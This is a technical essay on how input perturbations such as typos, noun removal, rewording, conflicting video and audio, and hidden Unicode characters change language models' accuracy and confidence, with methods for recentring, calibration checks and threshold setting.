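Answer bias can also separate confidence from accuracy. Suppose half of a test's right answers are Yes and half are No, and the model gives every right answer log-odds of 2. It then answers every question correctly with a confidence of 0.88. A perturbation adds 3 to the log-odds of No on every question. On the Yes questions, the log-odds of the right answer fall from 2 to −1, so the model wrongly answers No with a confidence of 0.73. On the No questions, they rise from 2 to 5, so the model still answers correctly, with a confidence of 0.99. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but average confidence falls only from 0.88 to 0.86.

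Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found a strong effect of this kind when they removed all the nouns from language-inference questions, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI and ANLI, the model can also answer that the sentences contradict each other or that neither relation holds, whereas RTE accepts only yes or no. People wrote the ANLI items specifically to fool strong models.

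The researchers also corrected for the bias by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items from its score on each item, then picking the answer with the highest remaining score. The table gives some of the results, with ANLI limited to its first round.

| Model and test | Share of the most common answer, clean to altered | Accuracy points lost | Points lost after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
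| Muse Glimmer 30B, MNLI | 63% to 96% | 31.9 | 25.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, ANLI | 56% to 97% | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, RTE | 64% to 99% | 32.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RTE | 51% to 90% | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ANLI | 39% to 59% | 32.3 | 32.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, RTE | 62% to 60% | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o, MNLI | 38% to 65% | 28.2 | 20.9 |

Recentring recovered about 10 points for Qwen3.8-27B on RTE, less than a third of the loss, and nothing on ANLI. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 97% of the ANLI items, yet recentring recovered only 1.8 points.

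A lopsided set of answers doesn't always mean that recentring will help, as the Yes/No example shows. After the push towards No, the log-odds of Yes are −1 on half the questions and −5 on the other half. Subtracting their average of −3 gives 2 and −2, so every answer is right again. If the perturbation had destroyed the evidence and left every question at −1, the model would also answer No to every question, but recentring would turn every score into zero, leaving nothing to distinguish the Yes questions from the No questions. Muse Glimmer's ANLI result looks much more like this second case.

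Recentring also assumes that the right answers are fairly balanced. On a test where 90% of the right answers are No, it would turn many correct answers into errors.

Large and closed models also show this bias. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. Its raw accuracy suggested that it kept 22% of its above-chance performance, but the figure was 49% after recentring. GPT-4o switched almost entirely to "No", as discussed later with combined scores.

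This is good evidence that altered input can push models towards one answer. The effect on confidence is inferred from the arithmetic, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report no confidence values. Removing nouns is also a much harsher change than adding typos. Human readers in earlier experiments found many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label, so it may be reasonable for a model to answer "neutral" more often on such items.

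It is less clear whether milder edits push answers in a particular direction. Yu and colleagues compared each altered French question with a version that left out the altered words. The altered words still helped all six models on average, because the right answer had a larger lead with them than without them. But on the questions that Gemma-3-4B got wrong only after the edits, the right answer did better without those words. This suggests that a misspelled word can sometimes mislead a model instead of just giving it less information. That last comparison exaggerates the effect, because it includes only questions that the model got wrong after the edits.

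### Calibration on clean text may not carry over

A model may be less accurate on altered text than on clean text even when its confidence is the same. The clearest example in the French study is Qwen3-14B's answers with a confidence between 40% and 50%. Their average confidence was near 46% in both conditions, but accuracy was 50.91% on the clean questions and 33.58% on the heavily altered ones. A user who had checked this band only on clean text would have overestimated the model's accuracy on the altered questions.

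This evidence is weaker than it looks because Yu and colleagues picked the band as an illustration from six models with ten bands each. The percentages fit counts such as 56 out of 110 and 45 out of 134, which would make the difference about 2.8 standard errors. That would be convincing if they had chosen the band in advance. The two groups also contain different questions, since an edit that lowers confidence can move an answer from a higher band into this one.

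The overall results suggest that calibration carried over well from clean to altered text. Qwen3-14B's calibration error was 6.49 points on clean text and 6.02 on heavily altered text, and its best-fitting temperature was 1.22 on both. Temperatures fitted on clean questions reduced calibration error for all six models at both levels of alteration. None of the 12 changes in calibration error between clean and altered text was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

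An overall figure can still hide errors that cancel out. Khan and Misri (2026) give an example in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* from Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options the user supplies. On clean text, its calibration error was 0.073 across all items, but its confidence was 0.05 too low on items with three to five options and 0.22 too high on items with 12 options. Correcting both groups with a single temperature raised the overall error to 0.173.

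The French results also vary by task. With heavy keyboard typos, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on review ratings fell from 56.88% to 50.63%, and its calibration error rose from 16.16 to 20.46 points. On language inference, accuracy fell further, from 75.63% to 67.50%, but calibration error dropped from 7.71 to 6.69 points. Each result comes from 160 questions, so the exact changes are noisy.

Khan and Misri also measured how well a correction fitted on clean text worked on altered text. Under their worst perturbation, the correction gave 63% of the benefit of recalibration. The loss was more noticeable than in the French study, but this result comes from one small model and synthetic items that another model had labelled.

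These results show that calibration can shift, but often only slightly. A calibration shift is as much a description of the problem as a cause of it, because answer bias and overconfident reasoning would each produce one.

### Reasoning can settle the answer before the last token

When a model writes out its reasoning, the probability of the final answer token depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. If *x* is the question, *r* is one possible piece of reasoning and *a* is the answer, the overall probability of the answer is

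$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The log-probability of the final token gives only *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*), the probability of the answer given the input and the reasoning the model wrote. Suppose the reasoning leads to Yes 70% of the time and to No 30% of the time, and the model then gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99. The recorded confidence is 0.99 in every run, although the overall probability of Yes is about 0.70. If a perturbation makes the reasoning lead to Yes only 55% of the time, the recorded confidence will still be 0.99.

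Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, found this kind of saturation under perturbation. Each question came with a video, a sound recording and a text passage that all depicted the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. The models could choose one of four answers or abstain. When all three were replaced, abstaining was the right choice about 98% of the time.

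The table shows average confidence followed by accuracy, both in per cent, for three of the models on the half of the benchmark that used AI-generated video and sound.

| Model and prompt | None replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct, direct | 94.9 / 91.0 | 91.2 / 83.9 | 86.8 / 63.8 | 80.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct, reasoning | 100.0 / 95.3 | 100.0 / 88.7 | 100.0 / 67.9 | 100.0 / 57.1 |
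| VideoLLaMA2, direct | 93.2 / 91.0 | 89.9 / 83.8 | 83.1 / 68.2 | 72.8 / 16.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2, reasoning | 99.9 / 91.2 | 99.9 / 85.4 | 99.7 / 70.0 | 99.1 / 14.2 |
| VITA-1.5, direct | 93.1 / 87.1 | 88.1 / 77.3 | 81.0 / 56.6 | 75.5 / 44.3 |
| VITA-1.5, reasoning | 84.5 / 87.4 | 78.8 / 78.4 | 72.3 / 57.9 | 63.8 / 45.0 |

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-Omni Instruct's confidence fell as the inputs became less consistent, though much less than its accuracy did. With reasoning, its confidence stayed at 100%. Six of the eight models with available token probabilities had confidence near 100% at every level of input consistency when they reasoned. VITA-1.5 was an exception, as reasoning made it less confident.

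The size of the effect is harder to judge. Two of the six saturated models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, had confidence above 95% at every level even with the direct prompt. Renormalising may also have made the saturation worse. Reasoning increased the calibration error for the five models whose confidence Al Nazi and colleagues renormalised over the answer options, but the error fell or stayed the same for the three measured by raw token probability.

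The most useful comparison for ordinary perturbations is between replacing none of the three inputs and replacing one, because two inputs still support the right answer. With two replaced, the three inputs may all show different things, which makes the answer key harder to justify. Replacing one input lowered Qwen3-Omni Instruct's accuracy with reasoning from 95.3% to 88.7%, with no change in confidence. The same result may not hold for typos, because replacing an input creates a conflict between whole inputs, and not all of them are text.

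*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested an explanation for why confidence and accuracy move apart, using models that answer questions about images. The explanation is that as the reasoning converges on a conclusion, it makes the matching answer easy to predict, even if the conclusion is wrong. In one example where the right answer was 2 inches, the model's confidence in "3 inches" rose sharply as its reasoning approached that conclusion. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

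Reasoning length doesn't explain this, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. Experiments that masked parts of the reasoning also supported the explanation. Agreement between ten sampled answers remained a reliable measure and often improved with reasoning. This is consistent with the formula, since each sample can follow a different line of reasoning.

Text-only reasoning shows a similar pattern. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured how likely a model's eventual answer was after each step of its reasoning on mathematics problems. For gpt-oss-20b, the probability was mostly near its starting or final level, and a single sentence usually caused the jump between them. gpt-oss-20b settled on its answer after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens, while Gemma-4-26B often did so after only 13% to 23%.

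Neither of these two studies perturbed the input. There is good evidence that reasoning can inflate the final token's probability, and the omni-modal results show saturation under perturbation, but no single experiment here links the two for misspelled or reworded text. Reasoning also can't explain the French results or most of the noun-removal results, because the models in those tests answered directly.

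### Does confidence itself survive rewording?

A confidence score might also change just because the instructions are worded differently. Xia and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with ten methods of estimating confidence, 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. They paired each question with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence across the versions that produced equivalent answers.

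The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the instructions, so a score of 1 means confidence did not vary. A second measure, sensitivity, is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. The table gives average results on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
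| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| The same, adjusted by Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state after the question | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Confidence was mostly stable across instructions. The token-probability score had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and most other methods varied less. But many of the stable methods also gave almost the same confidence to answers with different meanings. The last method in the table uses only the question as input, so its score can't depend on the answer. If a perturbation made the model switch to another answer, that score could change only because the question had changed.

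Robustness can also be high just because the scores span a narrow range. Platt scaling fits a simple curve that rescales scores without changing their order. It separated right from wrong answers as well as the unadjusted token probabilities did, with both scoring 0.68. But it squeezed the scores into a narrower range, which reduced both the variation across instructions and the difference between answers. Its robustness score of 0.99 therefore doesn't make the adjusted probabilities more informative.

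These results cover only rewordings that left the answer's meaning unchanged, so they leave out the cases a robustness test most needs to detect. Stable confidence can also be badly calibrated. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, token probabilities had a robustness of 0.95 but a calibration error of 0.39.

### Telling the causes apart

Accuracy and average confidence alone aren't enough to determine why they diverged. The table lists the evidence for each explanation and the extra quantity needed to test it.

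| Explanation | Demonstrated | Still inferred | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push towards one answer | Removing nouns led several models to favour one answer | That the bias keeps average confidence high | Scores for every option, and the share of each answer |
| A change in calibration | Confidence and accuracy shifted within one band; a clean-text correction lost some of its benefit in a small model | That typos usually cause a large shift | Confidence and correctness for each item, by task and confidence band |
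| Reasoning that fixes the answer early | Confidence stayed near 100% as inputs conflicted; reasoning inflated token probabilities on unaltered inputs | That the same mechanism explains failures on reworded text | Agreement between repeated full runs |

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under perturbation while average confidence stays at 0.85. The tester can start by checking how often the model answers Yes and No, which requires no further model runs. If the share of No rises from 50% to 80% on a balanced test, and recentring restores accuracy to 75%, a bias toward No probably accounts for most of the loss. That bias should also raise the log-odds of the correct answer where No is right and lower them where Yes is right. A loss of evidence would instead move the log-odds in both groups closer to zero.

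If the answer shares hardly change, the tester can next check accuracy within each confidence band, separately for each task. The tester can also fit a temperature on one set of clean questions and apply it to both the clean and altered versions of a second set. If the temperature works much worse on the altered versions, calibration has probably changed. A few dozen answers in a single band are too little evidence for that conclusion.

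For a model that writes out its reasoning, the tester should also regenerate the whole response, reasoning included, several times on a sample of clean and altered questions. If the runs agree 90% of the time on clean questions and 65% on altered ones, while the final token's probability stays at 0.99, the model has become less certain. The final token's probability doesn't show this because it is conditioned on the reasoning already written. If the runs still agree often when the answer is wrong, the model is making the same mistake consistently, and the share of answers going to each option can show whether it favours one.

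## Using clean confidence to predict which answers will change

Yu and colleagues found that most harmful flips in the French tests came from answers with narrow margins. This suggests that a tester could spot many fragile answers from the clean run, without any perturbed runs. Clean confidence ranks answers by their risk of flipping fairly well, but some very confident answers still flip.

### The flip condition

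In the two-word version of the Danube example, Yes leads No by a logit margin of 2 on the clean question. One typo lowers Yes by 1 and raises No by 0.5. This reduces the margin by 1.5, so the answer stays Yes. Four typos lower Yes by 2 and raise No by 1. This reduces the margin by 3, which is more than the original 2, so the answer changes to No.

With more than two options, let *a* be the clean answer, *z* the clean logits, Δ the change in each logit, and γ the clean margin between *a* and its strongest competitor. The answer can change to *b* only if *b*'s logit rises relative to *a*'s by at least the amount it was behind, so Δ(*b*) − Δ(*a*) ≥ *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*) ≥ γ.

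$$\Delta_b - \Delta_a \;\ge\; z_a - z_b \;\ge\; \gamma$$

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026), a paper on image classifiers, restates this using the overall size of the movement, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

$$\gamma \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The right-hand side is 1.58 for one typo, which rules out a flip, and 3.16 for four typos, which allows one. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a flip, because the logits may move without favouring a competitor, for example when they all rise by the same amount.

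A large margin therefore protects an answer only against movements smaller than the margin, and the clean run doesn't show how large the movement will be. An answer with a margin below 0.05 can flip from rounding alone, as the batching tests showed.

It is hard to set a useful limit in advance on how much rewording a prompt will change the log-probability of the right answer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) derives an approximate upper limit for two prompts with the same meaning by multiplying the distance between their internal representations by how steeply the log-probability changes with the representation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from near 0 to about 70 across the layers, which made the limit too high to rule out large changes. The derivation also assumes that the two representations are close together, so the limit may not hold at such distances.

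The alternative is to measure the movement on a sample. Kalita and Singh perturbed a set of calibration images, recorded √2 times the largest movement for each, and used a high quantile of those values as a threshold. A new image passes if its clean margin is above the threshold. This method needs no answer key, and it limits the probability that an image passes and its answer then changes, provided the new images resemble the calibration images.

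At a limit of 5%, 23.2% of images passed, and the limit held in all 84 runs. The guarantee alone would allow more than a fifth of the images that passed to flip, because the 5% is a share of all images, but only about one in a thousand did. The method uses only logits, so it could also work for multiple-choice questions, but Kalita and Singh tested it only on images.

### How well clean confidence ranks the risk

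The usual measure of a risk ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item whose answer flipped had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item whose answer didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *ProSA*. They put multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge into 12 prompt templates and calculated, for each question, the share of template pairs in which one template produced a correct answer and the other a wrong one. For example, a question answered correctly under 9 of the 12 templates has 27 such pairs out of 66, a score of 0.41. In three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, confidence was highest on the questions with the lowest scores.

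The introduction to *ProSA* describes its measure as confidence in the correct answer, but the formula averages the probability of the most likely token over all 12 templates. The result therefore shows that this average confidence is correlated with stability, but it doesn't show that confidence on a single clean run predicts stability. A question that the model gets wrong on all 12 templates also counts as perfectly stable.

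Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction directly in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They took 500 MMLU questions with six rewrites of each, kept the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form, and used the clean logit margin to predict which rewrites would cause a wrong answer.

| Model | Rewrites tested | Harmful flips | AUROC, clean margin | AUROC, margin and internal movement |
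|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2,394 | 8.06% | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2,568 | 7.20% | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The last column adds two measurements of how far the rewrite moved the model's internal state. They improve the predictions, which is consistent with the flip condition, since it depends on both the margin and the movement. But measuring the movement requires running the rewritten question through most of the network, and the tester could get the new answer itself with little more computation.

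The clean margin also can't predict which rewrite of a question will lead to a wrong answer, because it is the same for all six. Of the 399 questions that Qwen answered correctly in their original form, it answered 93 incorrectly under at least one rewrite, and it answered 92 of those correctly under at least one other.

In some of the failures, the model may have been right to change its answer. In an AI-assisted audit, three of the six kinds of rewrite failed a strict check that the task was unchanged. The combined score ranked the other three kinds about as well as it ranked all six, although those three included only 19 failures.

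Predictions are less reliable when the added text misleads the model. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked five vision-language models questions about images, then changed the prompts in three ways. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models when two clean measures were used to predict which answers would be right after the change.

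| Change to the prompt | Entropy over the options | Correct-answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning suppressed | 0.565–0.740 | 0.731–0.958 |
| Reasoning started with a false claim | 0.605–0.814 | 0.611–0.945 |
| Misleading caption added | 0.487–0.710 | 0.635–0.732 |

Correct-answer probability had its best result, 0.958, on the model SpaceR with reasoning suppressed, where entropy scored 0.732. Much of that gap probably comes from questions SpaceR got wrong on the clean prompt. A confident wrong answer has low entropy, which suggests it is safe, but it also has low correct-answer probability, which suggests it is likely to be wrong again. For answers that start out right, correct-answer probability is the same as confidence, so it should rank items similarly to entropy. Correct-answer probability also requires an answer key, so it can't be used to screen live questions.

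Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, asked a fine-tuned medical model Yes/No questions about chest X-rays. Entropy from one clean run predicted which answers would change under paraphrasing, with an AUROC of 0.823 on 861 questions from a hospital outside the training data. With only two options, entropy and the size of the margin between Yes and No rank the questions identically by confidence.

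Accepting only the most certain 80% of answers reduced the share that were wrong from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share that flipped from 12.1% to 5.7%. These reductions are useful, but the accepted group still included more than a third of the answers that flipped.

A poor model can also have a high AUROC. Another model in the same study answered Yes to 89.6% of the questions and had an AUROC of 0.95. It rarely changed its answers, and the answers it did change were among its least confident. The flip rate and accuracy should therefore appear next to the AUROC.

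### Confident answers that still flip

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on clean confidence. It tested Laya, the small option-choosing model from the calibration tests, and Jev 1.13, a commercial model of the same type. For each short request to a voice assistant, the models chose the request's purpose from five options.

Brom and Weigang chose confidence thresholds on clean requests so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. They applied these thresholds to requests with typos in 10% of words, swapped words, and missing accents and punctuation. The last two columns show how often accuracy on the accepted answers fell below 95% across many random calibration samples.

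| Model and language | Overall accuracy, clean to noisy | Failures on clean text | Failures on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3% to 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned, English | 97.3% to 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Jev 1.13, Portuguese | 95.0% to 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev 1.13, English | 96.1% to 94.8% | 0% | 75% |

Fine-tuned Laya was right on 97.3% of clean requests, so a threshold chosen to accept as many answers as possible at 95% accuracy would have accepted nearly all of them. The noise lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the 2.3-point margin. These failures therefore don't show that the most confident answers are fragile. Jev was right on only 95.0% of the clean Portuguese requests, so its threshold had to be stricter, which probably explains why it failed much less often.

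In a second, more worrying experiment, a search program repeatedly applied the typo that most lowered the probability of fine-tuned Laya's clean decision. One typo changed 27.5% of 200 Portuguese decisions, and three changed 77.5%. The decisions that flipped had a median clean probability of 0.9999. In an English example, dropping one letter from "open temperature" changed the decision from a weather query, with a probability of 0.9993, to playing music. The log-odds of the weather query fell by more than 7.

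The search picks the worst typo it can find, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary typing. But they show that a decision can flip even when the model gives it a high probability. The decisions that didn't flip covered the same range of confidence, so no cut-off separated them from the ones that did.

### Good rankings and failed thresholds

Confidence can rank answers well even when a threshold based on it fails. Suppose a tester chooses a confidence threshold of 0.9 on 1,000 clean questions, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted answers, and 800 answers are above it. A perturbation then causes harmful flips but no corrections, and the answers to the same 800 questions stay above the threshold.

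| | Confidence of 0.9 or more | Confidence below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 |
| Right when clean | 776 (97%) | 150 (75%) |
| Harmful flips | 24 | 75 |
| Right when perturbed | 752 (94%) | 75 (37.5%) |

Of the answers that were correct on the clean inputs, 3% of the confident ones change, compared with half of the others. Clean confidence predicts which answers will change with an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as in the chest X-ray study. However, accuracy above the confidence threshold falls from 97% to 94%, which is below the target.

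The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how often answers flip, so a score can rank answers well and still predict the wrong flip rate. Hu and colleagues trained their combined score on MMLU and applied it to Qwen's answers on ReClor, a set of logical-reasoning questions. It ranked the rewrites well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but predicted that 10.0% would fail when only 2.5% did. The clean margin alone ranked them better, at 0.956, but these figures are imprecise because only 15 rewrites failed.

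A 3% flip rate also doesn't guarantee that any single answer will stay the same. The 24 confident answers that flipped had passed the same threshold as the 752 that didn't. Clean confidence can help a tester decide which answers to check first, but any guarantee of accuracy or stability must be based on measurements on perturbed inputs.

### When testing perturbed copies adds information

The direct way to test whether rewording changes a particular answer is to reword the question several times and count the changes. Clean confidence takes less compute, but it is only a substitute for that test.

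Perturbed copies are less clearly useful for finding wrong answers. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur, and scored how consistent the classifier's predictions were. On clean images, this score was worse at detecting errors than ordinary confidence. For one group of classifiers, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Consistency adds information only if the changes affect right and wrong answers with the same clean logits differently. On clean images, the effects barely differed. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

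Consistency did better when the input had already misled the classifier. On images with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. When an attacker had altered images to make wrong predictions look confident, consistency separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Blurring probably helps because it removes some of the noise, which changes predictions that depended on it.

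A similar test for text would be to correct the spelling and see whether the answer changes. That is untested here, and it may add little. In Kalita and Singh's image experiments, consistency improved a detector's AUROC by only 0.002 when they tested it on noise after training it on other kinds of corruption.

For language models, there is some evidence that stability inside the network helps predict whether an answer is right. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) pushed a model's final internal state in the direction that made its chosen token less likely. They recorded, among other things, how hard a push it took to change the token, and trained a classifier on these measurements to predict whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was about 6 points higher than the best earlier method's, and its calibration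 error was about 55% lower. The classifier also used the model's original probabilities and margins, so the comparison doesn't show how much stability contributed. The method also needs access to the model's internal states and a set of answers marked right or wrong for training.

### Setting a threshold for noisy use

The calibration questions should resemble the questions the system will receive, including their typos. If real noisy questions with known answers are scarce, the tester can add realistic noise to clean ones. It also helps to check the noisy questions separately, because if 90% of users type carefully, a threshold can meet its target overall and still miss it for the other 10%.

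The threshold also needs a margin for sampling error. If we choose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted calibration answers are right, the true accuracy is often slightly below 95%, because the sample only just meets the target. Brom and Weigang tested this sort of rule in 190 evaluations where the calibration and test items were of the same kind, and in 147 of them it did not reliably meet its target.

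A method called Learn then Test kept it in all 190. The method starts with the highest threshold that accepts enough answers to test. When *c* of the *n* accepted answers are right, it calculates the probability of getting at least *c* right if the true accuracy were only 95%.

$$p = P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\,0.95) \ge c\big)$$

If *p* is 0.05 or less, the threshold passes and the method tests the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The smallest group that can pass is 59 accepted answers, all of them right. A group of 200 can pass with at most 4 wrong answers.

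In the 1,000-question example, a threshold of 0.9 would pass this test on clean text, where 776 of the 800 answers are right, but fail it on perturbed text, where 752 are right. Suppose 500 of the 800 answers have a confidence of at least 0.99, and 490 of those are right after the perturbation. A threshold of 0.99 would then pass on perturbed text, but the system would answer 50% of the questions by itself instead of 80%.

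Fitting a temperature first makes little difference to the choice, because the method uses only the order of the confidence scores and a temperature mostly preserves that order.

Learn then Test guarantees its result only for new questions of the same kind as those in the calibration set, and small differences can matter. When Brom and Weigang applied thresholds to fresh requests from the same dataset, Learn then Test failed in two of six cases. In the worse one, 30% of the thresholds missed a 99% target. The tester should periodically recheck the threshold on recent questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend setting a new threshold for each hospital.

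A model can also meet an accuracy target when many of its answers change, as long as the newly correct answers offset the newly wrong ones. In Tran's early results, confusable words changed around fifty answers in each model, but accuracy barely changed. Where users need the same answer each time, the tester can set a separate target for stability. The calculation is the same, except that *c* is the number of accepted answers that stayed the same under perturbation, so it doesn't require an answer key.

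## Combining correctness and confidence in one score

Testers who record both correctness and confidence often merge them into a single number, which is easier to rank and plot but can hide information that the separate measurements would show. For example, a study of hidden characters in computer code, first posted in December 2024, used a confidence score that mostly repeats accuracy and can't reveal confident errors.

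### The hidden-character study

The researchers took 300 pairs of JavaScript code and plain-language descriptions from a public set of 2,644 LeetCode problems. They asked each model to answer Yes or No to whether the code and description matched. Every description was correct, so the right answer was always Yes. They limited answers to one token because an earlier run with longer answers gave erratic averages.

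They then altered the code in four ways that a person reading it on a screen would hardly notice. They stored characters in a different order from the one displayed ("reordering"), added characters that take up no space, added text that the display hides ("deletions"), or replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. They applied each change at five levels, from 20% to 100% of the characters it could affect. Only some characters have look-alikes, so the 100% level altered less text with look-alikes than with the other three methods.

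The three OpenAI models were two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first release of GPT-4o. They date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are not a guide to current systems. All three answered every clean question correctly. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the altered code.

| Model and change | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), reordering | 72.7 | 54.7 | 47.3 | 27.7 | 16.3 |
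| Invisible characters | 65.7 | 58.0 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 47.7 |
| Deletions | 60.3 | 42.7 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 15.3 |
| Look-alikes | 86.7 | 69.3 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024), reordering | 46.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| Invisible characters | 66.3 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 48.3 | 56.7 |
| Deletions | 34.7 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| Look-alikes | 84.0 | 72.7 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), reordering | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
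| Invisible characters | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Deletions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Look-alikes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The GPT-3.5 models mostly got worse as the changes grew. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, fell from 100% to between 0% and 2.3% at every size of change. Its confidence score also fell, from 80.92 on clean code to −19.08 with 40% reordering. A probability can't be negative, so the score must include something besides probability.

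### Inside the score

The researchers say they recorded the confidence of every wrong answer as −100. If those values had gone straight into the average, GPT-4o's score with 40% reordering would have been −100, because all 300 answers were wrong. The published score is −19.08, which is exactly the clean average of 80.92 minus 100. In the only other condition without a right answer, GPT-4o with 100% invisible characters, the published score of −18.54 is also the clean average, 81.46, minus 100. The researchers therefore seem to have assigned each wrong answer a *change* of −100 from the clean score.

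Let *a* be accuracy as a fraction, *m* the mean percentage confidence in right answers, and *C* the clean average. A right answer changes the score by *m* − *C* on average, and a wrong answer lowers it by 100.

$$\text{score} = C + a(m - C) - 100(1-a)$$

This assumes that the questions the model still answered correctly had the same average confidence on clean code as the rest. With 20% reordering, the older GPT-3.5's published score fell from 95.47 to 54.81, and its accuracy was 72.67%.

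$$54.81 = 95.47 + 0.7267\,(m - 95.47) - 27.33 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 77$$

Confidence among the right answers therefore fell by about 18 points, not the 41 implied by the published figures. Of those 41 points, 27 come from the penalty for wrong answers, which are already counted in the accuracy figure. If −100 were put directly into the average, *m* would have to be 113%, which is another reason to reject that reading.

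The same calculation works for the other conditions.

| Model and condition | Accuracy | Published score | Implied confidence in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), reordering 20% | 72.67% | 54.81 | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), deletions 100% | 15.33% | 1.74 | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024), deletions 60% | 17.00% | 3.93 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024), deletions 100% | 11.33% | 4.60 | 90% |
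| GPT-4o, reordering 40% | 0% | −19.08 | No right answers |

The published score hardly changes between the third and fourth rows, even though accuracy falls by about 6 points and average confidence in the remaining right answers rises from 54% to 90%. Those averages cover only 51 and 34 answers, so the rise may be partly chance.

The 36% in the second row is odd for a different reason. If Yes and No share nearly all the probability and the model returns the likelier one, its confidence can't be much below 50%. Either the model sampled its answers or much of the probability was on other tokens. If it sampled, some of the flips could be sampling noise.

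The formula also fits the other published results. With 40% look-alikes, for example, GPT-4o gave three right answers in 300, and their implied confidence is 95%. The implied confidence is between 36% and 100% in every condition with at least one right answer, so the researchers very probably used this formula.

The score doesn't depend on how confident the model was in its wrong answers. GPT-4o would score −19.08 whether its 300 wrong answers had an average probability of 0.51 or 0.999. When every answer is wrong, the score is the model's confidence on clean code minus 100. If the older GPT-3.5 had failed every reordered question, it would have scored −4.53, apparently beating GPT-4o, only because it was more confident on clean code.

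### What a "No" may mean

GPT-4o may have answered No because it couldn't interpret the altered code, or because it detected odd characters and rejected code that contained them. No may also have been the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that the changes can stop code from compiling, and a program that doesn't run arguably fails to do what its description says. If so, the answer key is wrong for much of the altered code, and GPT-3.5 was mistaken to answer Yes in those cases.

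A general preference for the word "No" could also contribute. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this preference in several models, including GPT-4o. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a single Yes/No token combines the effects of the model's verdict, its preference for a word and the order of the options.

The sudden collapse at 20% fits caution or a fair verdict better than a gradual loss of understanding. The hidden-character researchers favour caution, inferring that GPT-4o detects special characters very accurately and that "deterministic guardrails" then make it answer No. Their data don't establish this, because GPT-4o still answered Yes about 50 times in 6,000 and they didn't ask it whether it had seen anything unusual.

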